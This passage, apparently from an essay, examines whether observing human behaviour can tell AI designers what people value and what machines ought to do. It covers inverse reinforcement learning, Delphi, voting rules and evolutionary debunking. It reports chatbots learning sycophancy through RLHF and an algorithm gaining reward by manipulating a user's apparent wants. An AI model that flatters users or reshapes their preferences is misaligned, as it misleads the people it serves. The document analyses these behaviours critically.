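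Suppose a woman gets an extra reward of 900 when she enters the café and an extra penalty of 1,000 when she leaves, one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the penalty counts for 900 when she enters, so the two cancel out and she behaves exactly like a woman who gets neither. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.91 counts the penalty as 910 and calculates a net loss of 10, which could easily outweigh everything else she cares about. Since the two women behave alike, the algorithm will infer the same reward function for both, so it has to be badly wrong about at least one of them.

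Hardly anybody has wants like these. For the office worker who chose the park, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 barely affects which rewards fit. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. So they have shown that the inference can go badly wrong, but not that it usually does. To be confident that it hasn't gone wrong in a particular case, though, we need to know something in advance about what people are likely to want, and published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

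Almost identical behaviour can also come from opposite preferences. A man who slightly prefers tea might take it 50.1 per cent of the time, and one who slightly prefers coffee might take tea 49.9 per cent of the time. Telling them apart would take a very large number of mornings. If neither cares much, serving the wrong drink does little harm, but the same near-even split could come from a man who cares a great deal and chooses almost at random.

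*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that psychology and better data can improve models of behaviour, but not that they will ever remove every error. It therefore remains important to ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough to give a mostly accurate account of what people want.

### How people read one another

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Nobody in the office, for example, thinks that the man hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for an algorithm to infer the rest from data.

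The term "normative assumption" is slightly misleading. "This man usually gets what he wants" is an assumption about how he chooses, and someone can accept it without thinking that he *ought* to get what he wants. Other normative assumptions are closer to value judgements. If we say that Alice's real preference is the one she had before she smelled the doughnuts, we may be describing her or judging that preference to be the better one.

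The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can't interpret people as having beliefs and desires unless we take them to be largely rational. If he is right, we can dismiss the idea that the man hates tea and always chooses the worst option, because wanting something partly means being inclined to get it. This is a good reason to reject explanations that reverse all of a person's wants along with their planner, but it doesn't help with particular cases, such as a smoker who says he wants to quit. He is rational enough to count as having desires, but we still have to decide whether each cigarette shows what he wants or is a mistake.

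Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also lacks some evidence that we have. When I pick up a cup of tea, I usually know, without observing my own behaviour, that I wanted it. I can then suppose that other people are like me, much as I do when I infer that they feel pain. So the theorem shows that observing behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, but it leaves open whether other kinds of observation can.

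Our knowledge of ourselves is not always reliable. The men with their hands in cold water misremembered which trial had been worse. People notice others' biases more easily than their own. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, even the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

### Nothing definite to find

So far we have assumed that each person has a true reward function, even if it is hard to discover. In the 2019 essay "AI Alignment Problem: 'Human Values' Don't Actually Exist", Alexey Turchin argues instead that human values are useful descriptions of people and not real objects in their minds. On this view, an algorithm that can't decide between two reward functions may not be missing anything, because neither is the true one.

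"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes a less sweeping version of this argument. It argues that some human values may be impossible to measure on a common scale. Suppose a woman has to choose between caring for her father and taking a job abroad that she has wanted all her life. Even after long reflection, she may neither prefer one option nor value them equally. A reward function would have to give each option a number, which would make one better than the other or the two exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise should be enough to make her take the job, but it probably wouldn't be.

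Advertising creates a further problem. Suppose an algorithm shows a man a manipulative advertisement and he buys the product. The algorithm could record that he wanted the product, or that the advertisement made him act against what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit everything he does, with and without the advertisement. They also show that an algorithm rewarded for satisfying him can sometimes get more reward by changing what he seems to want to something easier to provide. If he had no definite wants before he saw the advertisement, it is hard to say that the algorithm overrode what he wanted.

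But wants can be indefinite in some respects and definite in others. No exact number of trees makes a forest, but there are certainly forests in Norway. There may be no fact about whether the customer in the cafeteria prefers cake to fruit, but there is surely a fact about whether she would like boiling soup poured over her hand. An algorithm could allow for this by keeping a range of reward functions and acting only on what they agree about. Someone would still have to decide which ones to include, because for every reward function that implies she hates being scalded, another fits her behaviour equally well and implies she loves it.

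## Would knowing what people value settle what ought to be done?

Suppose someone solves these problems, and we know exactly what the 1,000 people in a town value. The town's hospital wants a machine to decide who gets a scarce painkiller. Of the townspeople, 900 want the hospital to relieve whoever is in the most pain, 90 care mainly about their own relatives, and 10 enjoy the thought of strangers suffering. We still have to decide what the machine should do, given these values.

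### Whose values?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers can't avoid moral questions by building machines that learn from people. The designers still have to decide whose behaviour a machine should learn from, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. He says that studying what people do or believe won't answer these questions, because people could be mistaken.

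If the machine adds up everyone's satisfaction, and ten people enjoy a stranger's pain, their enjoyment will count slightly in favour of leaving the stranger in pain. William James, who thought that every demand creates some obligation, would have to accept this. To leave the ten out, we need a reason other than their small number, because equally few people in the town may refuse morphine on religious grounds, and we probably want the machine to respect their wishes. The obvious reason is that it is bad to enjoy strangers' suffering. Most of the townspeople may agree, and if they do, our account will show it. But if we rely on their agreement, we are assuming that a majority may decide whose wishes count.

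Gabriel also points out that following people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different goals. Suppose a patient tells the machine to give her a third dose. She intends to stop her pain, but the dose would damage her liver, so it isn't in her interest. Even if it were safe, the patient in the next bed might need it more. Knowing more about the two patients helps us see that these goals conflict, but we still have to choose between them.

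### "Machines ought to have our values"

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes two ways to give a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine imitates what people do or say. In anchored alignment, designers tie its behaviour to something they take to be valuable for its own sake. A machine that learned honesty by imitation would lie about as often as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your wife is.

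Imitation sometimes works well. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. But Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users to post racist and misogynistic remarks, and the company quickly shut it down. Kim and colleagues point out that the wheelchair would have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded street in New York. It behaved well because the designers had chosen considerate people for it to imitate.

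Someone could try to get from facts about people to conclusions about machines by adding a general premise:

- People value relieving whoever is in the most pain.
- Machines ought to have our values.
- So machines ought to value relieving whoever is in the most pain.

The proofs of Hume's law don't count against this argument, because its second premise is normative. Kim and colleagues accept that such a premise would fill the gap between "is" and "ought", but they reject it on the grounds that most people cheat a little and machines that imitated them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

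The point about cheating concerns behaviour. A woman who exaggerates her expenses may still value honesty, in which case a machine with her values would too. But people can have bad values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) note in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that whole societies have condoned slavery. On the general premise, a machine built in one of those societies ought to have approved of slavery as well.

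The premise needs qualification, but the charge that it defeats itself is too strong. If "our values" means everything that anybody values, no machine could have them all, because some people value what others detest. But a defender of the premise can limit it to the values we share, or those we would keep after careful thought. He then has to explain why the machine should have these values and not others. Pointing out that we have them isn't enough, since we have the others too.

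Kim and colleagues want to derive ethical principles from the logic of action instead. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security, and he wouldn't get away with it. So he can't rationally believe that everyone could act on his reasons. Observation plays a part in this argument, since what the shop would do is an empirical question. But the argument also depends on the principle that people should act only on reasons everyone could act on, which Kim and colleagues think rationality requires. The thief may reply that he is perfectly rational and is relying on other people not to steal.

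### Moving the gap

Some designers assume that each person has a utility function and use observation only to estimate it. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". He thinks that assuming human values take this form is already a normative commitment.

He is partly right. The claim that people's wants fit on a single scale is descriptive, and it may be false, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue. The normative claim is that a machine ought to maximise the total on that scale. Gabriel notes that machines trained to maximise a reward fit most easily with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to train them to respect rights, which limit what anyone may do to one person for the benefit of others. So a designer who chooses the usual reward-maximising methods may unknowingly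 favour one side of the old dispute between maximising theories and rights-based ones.

Spizzirri also says that a person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the machine. He uses this to illustrate Hume's law, but it is mainly an example of non-identifiability, because these are different facts about the person. Hume's law still applies once we know which of them is true. A man's sincere and deep belief that prisoners should not have painkillers does not settle whether they should.

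Designers could avoid a single scale by keeping several values separate and rejecting only those plans that some other plan beats in every respect. But if one plan for the painkiller relieves more pain and another shares the drug more equally, this method rejects neither, so the hospital still has to choose. Spizzirri says the machine must then weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a human being.

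Spizzirri mainly objects to fixed statements of values. Suppose designers train an assistant to get people's explicit approval before it does anything important. If people come to trust it like a friend, they may approve things they would once have refused, and the assistant will still be following its rule. He therefore wants machines whose values keep developing. This could help in situations nobody foresaw. But if the townspeople became crueller, a machine that kept learning from them would become crueller too, unless someone had decided which changes were improvements.

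Rodemann and colleagues, whose paper lists statistical faults in learning from human behaviour, describe alignment in a way that makes the normative question easy to see. Designers adjust a machine's parameters θ to reduce the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

where ω is the target, and f and g put the machine and the target into a form in which we can compare them. The alignment is empirical if ω is observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if ω comes from axioms chosen in advance. The formula is the same in both cases. A distance of zero means that the machine matches the target perfectly, but it doesn't mean that the target was a good one.

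Rodemann and colleagues prefer axioms because they think people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at following them. That is a good reason to trust a principle such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C". But the ten people who enjoy strangers' suffering may follow this principle perfectly. To rule out cruelty, we need an axiom about cruelty, which someone has to justify.

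### A machine that predicts moral verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to teach morality to a language model, Delphi, by training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from people paid to do small online tasks. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

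Delphi's verdicts often took account of details that mattered. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations that weren't in its training data, its verdicts matched the human judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model without this training.

The public could also put questions to Delphi on a website. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that, according to Delphi, it was okay to spend 15,000 or 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for your own children, but wasteful to spend 15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers. The site soon carried a disclaimer.

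Better training might correct such answers, but some critics objected to the whole project. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, pointed out that the data included judgements that weren't moral, such as that it's bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. They also noticed a tension in the makers' claim that the judgements were diverse, since a description of people's moral views should include conflicting views, but a guide to conduct that included them all would contradict itself.

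Talat, Blix and colleagues say in the published version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), that such a model can at best imitate a particular population at a particular time. They call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". People work out their ethics by arguing and dissenting from what most people accept, and an average of existing opinions can't replace that process. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, but the critics reply that anyone who issues a moral verdict is telling people what they ought to do. Rodemann and colleagues list Delphi among prescriptive approaches.

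Part of this dispute is about wording. "Most of our raters would call this wrong" is a descriptive statement, while "It's wrong" is normative. Delphi's 92.8 per cent is good evidence for many statements of the first kind. Delphi's makers could have put "according to our raters" before every answer, much as Searle's anthropologist could put value words in inverted commas. But this would not help if another program used the answers to decide what to do. The makers suggested using Delphi as a component of other AI systems, and such a system would treat the raters' opinions as instructions.

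*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, is more careful. The preprint says Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time, while the journal version says Delphi's predictions match the raters' labels that often. It describes the raters as mainly educated white Americans and doesn't necessarily endorse their judgements. It also reports 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, and a rise from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent for GPT-3 when it is given some examples to follow. So GPT-3's low score seems to have been partly due to the lack of examples showing what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

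LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no test could show that a machine's moral verdicts are right, as opposed to popular. Scoring a machine's answers requires a list of correct ones, and anyone who writes such a list for ethics assumes that there are objective moral truths. Some researchers use moral dilemmas as tests, but philosophers designed these cases to bring out conflicts between theories. For example, a utilitarian may say that you should push one person off a bridge to save five, while a follower of Kant says that you must not.

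This is convincing about dilemmas, but a test made up of easier cases might still be useful. If a machine approved of torturing children for fun, most of us would conclude that something was wrong with it, whatever we thought about moral truth. We would be relying on our own judgement that such torture is wrong, not merely on the fact that most people share that judgement.

### Learning to flatter

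A chatbot trained on people's choices between answers may learn to agree with its users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that this tendency often grows during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that developers intend as a correction. It proposes that if raters reward agreement, the reward function gives agreement higher scores, and further training makes the chatbot agree even more.

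A small bias in raters' preferences can have a large effect on a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and in 55 per cent of comparisons raters prefer the answer that agrees. On the usual assumption about how people choose, the reward for agreeing is about 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting. One common training method is designed to multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(λr), where r is the reward and λ measures how much weight the method gives to reward over staying close to the original chatbot. The results are then scaled to add up to 1. If λ is 10, agreeing becomes about 7.4 times as likely as correcting, so the chatbot agrees 88 per cent of the time.

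Recent measurements suggest that raters have such a bias, but not a uniform one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. In another study, preferred answers were slightly more flattering than rejected ones in four datasets. The paper's own study covers three sets of ratings and accounts for whether agreement was justified. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

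Approval is some evidence of what people value. A student who asks a chatbot to check her proof may enjoy hearing that it is correct, but she presumably wants to hear that only if it's true. Her rating shows which answer pleased her when she read it. It would be better evidence of what she values if she gave it after finding out whether the proof worked.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister. It tells him that he was, and he rates the answer highly. Even if he still prefers that answer after thinking about it for a year, his sister hasn't rated it. His rating may be excellent evidence of what he values, unlike the student's, which was poor evidence of what she valued, but we would still have to ask how much his sister's interests should count.

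### Correcting our values first

One reply is that machines should follow the values people would have after correcting their mistakes. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. As Jiang and colleagues explain, he later thought that ethics also had to work from general principles, revising judgements and principles until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

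Suppose a nurse believes that the patient in the most pain should always be treated first. She also thinks that a child with a moderately painful burn should be treated before a murderer with a worse one. She could change her principle to account for what people deserve, or she could decide that her judgement about the murderer was only resentment. Another nurse who starts with the same two beliefs may resolve the conflict the other way. Both could end up with consistent views, and an observer who recorded every step of their reasoning wouldn't learn from the record which of them was right.

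In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggested that a powerful machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This is similar to consulting Railton's fully informed adviser on behalf of everyone. What people would want under those conditions is very hard to discover, and it is still a fact about them, so we would need a reason to act on it.

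Someone also has to choose the conditions under which people make their judgements. For example, the townspeople could watch films of patients in agony before they decide how to share out the painkiller. The films might show them how much the patients suffer, or might upset them so much that they forget about patients who suffer quietly. People who enjoy suffering might watch the same films and want more of it. We can give good reasons for showing the films or for not showing them, but they will be reasons about what makes a judgement *better*.

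### Agreement instead of truth

People will continue to disagree about morality, so Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can accept on reflection. He doesn't think designers need to find the true morality. He considers three ways to find fair principles. Designers could look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights, or ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. They could also combine everyone's views by a method such as voting.

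The method matters even if we know exactly what everybody wants. Suppose a hospital committee of five has to choose a rule for sharing out the painkiller.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First come, first served | Worst pain first | Lottery |
| 2 | Worst pain first | Lottery | First come, first served |

If each member votes for one rule, "first come, first served" wins by three votes to two. Under another method, the Borda count, a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. "Worst pain first" then wins with 7 points, compared with 6 for "first come, first served" and 2 for the lottery. Knowing the members' preferences doesn't enable us to decide which method to use. They could vote on the method, but they would need a method for that vote too.

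A vote can also be unjust. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the right to vote. Gabriel can answer, surely correctly, that this procedure wasn't fair, but he then needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on the result of the vote. So his proposal still requires value judgements. Its advantage is that people who will never agree about religion, or about whether pleasure is the only good, may still agree about what is fair.

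### The duties of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. We don't expect a good maths teacher to give pupils whatever marks they would like, or a pharmacist to hand over anything a customer asks for. A chatbot that serves as a general assistant would likewise have duties from its job, which is why it shouldn't flatter the student whose proof is faulty, whether or not she would like it to.

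Observers can learn a great deal about the norms of a role, but these norms, like the rules of promising or slavery, give us only a qualified "ought". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore add that everyone with a relevant interest should negotiate and agree on the norms. This requirement excludes the norms of slavery, since slaves would never have agreed to them. The answer is attractive, but it raises again the question of who counts. A pharmacist's norms affect customers and doctors, who can negotiate, but also laboratory animals and people not yet born, who can't.

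### Moral judgements as evidence

Moral realists believe that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion. They can treat people's judgements as evidence of those truths, even though the judgements are sometimes wrong. W. D. Ross likened the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the observations scientists start from. Following this idea, two researchers trained a program on the judgements of professional ethicists.

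Kim and colleagues object that ethicists disagree, that irrelevant details influence moral intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. They add that we can't check whether experts are reliable unless we already know some moral truths. But we can sometimes tell that someone is badly placed to answer a question without knowing the answer ourselves. A judge who is drunk, or whose brother is on trial, is more likely to make mistakes about the facts, and it is reasonable to trust his moral judgement less too. If many careful and impartial people still agree that cruelty is wrong, a realist can count their agreement as evidence that it is.

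Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a reason to doubt such evidence even when the judges are sober and impartial. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true. (One species *is* native to Australia.) But you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have had the same effect whether it was true or not. Some philosophers think that evolution is like the pill:

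1. Natural selection strongly influenced our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. So our values are unjustified.

The argument is most persuasive when applied to particular values. Parents who cared more for their own children than for strangers' probably left more descendants, whether or not such favouritism is right. That might lead us to give less weight to the 90 townspeople who care mainly about their relatives. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values in this way but not impartial concern for everyone. A critic could reply that impartial concern may have grown out of feelings that evolved because cooperation helped people survive and reproduce.

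If the argument succeeds against all our values, the realist has no evidence left. We couldn't avoid the problem by telling the machine to follow whatever moral theory is true, because the judgement that it should do so is also one of ours. Dale and Saad think this sweeping version of the argument is probably the least plausible. When an argument would overturn many of our beliefs, we may have more reason to reject it than to give them up. But they warn that a machine might accept the argument and change its values, even if the argument is bad.

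They favour a "parliamentary" approach to uncertainty, in which several moral views share influence over what a machine does. This seems sensible when nobody knows which view is right, though someone has to decide how much influence each view gets.

Sharon Street, who developed one of the best-known arguments of this kind, concludes that moral truths depend on us. On her view, called constructivism, they are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to our actual moral attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. It would be silly to worry that our upbringing has misled us about which fork to use, because our attitudes determine which fork is correct.

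If Street is right, an accurate account of people's attitudes would bring us much closer to knowing what they ought to do, although we would also need to know the right procedure. But Charles Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If these women's attitudes survived the procedure, a constructivist would have to say that killing their brothers was their duty, and that a machine built to help them do what they ought to do would be right to help with the killing.
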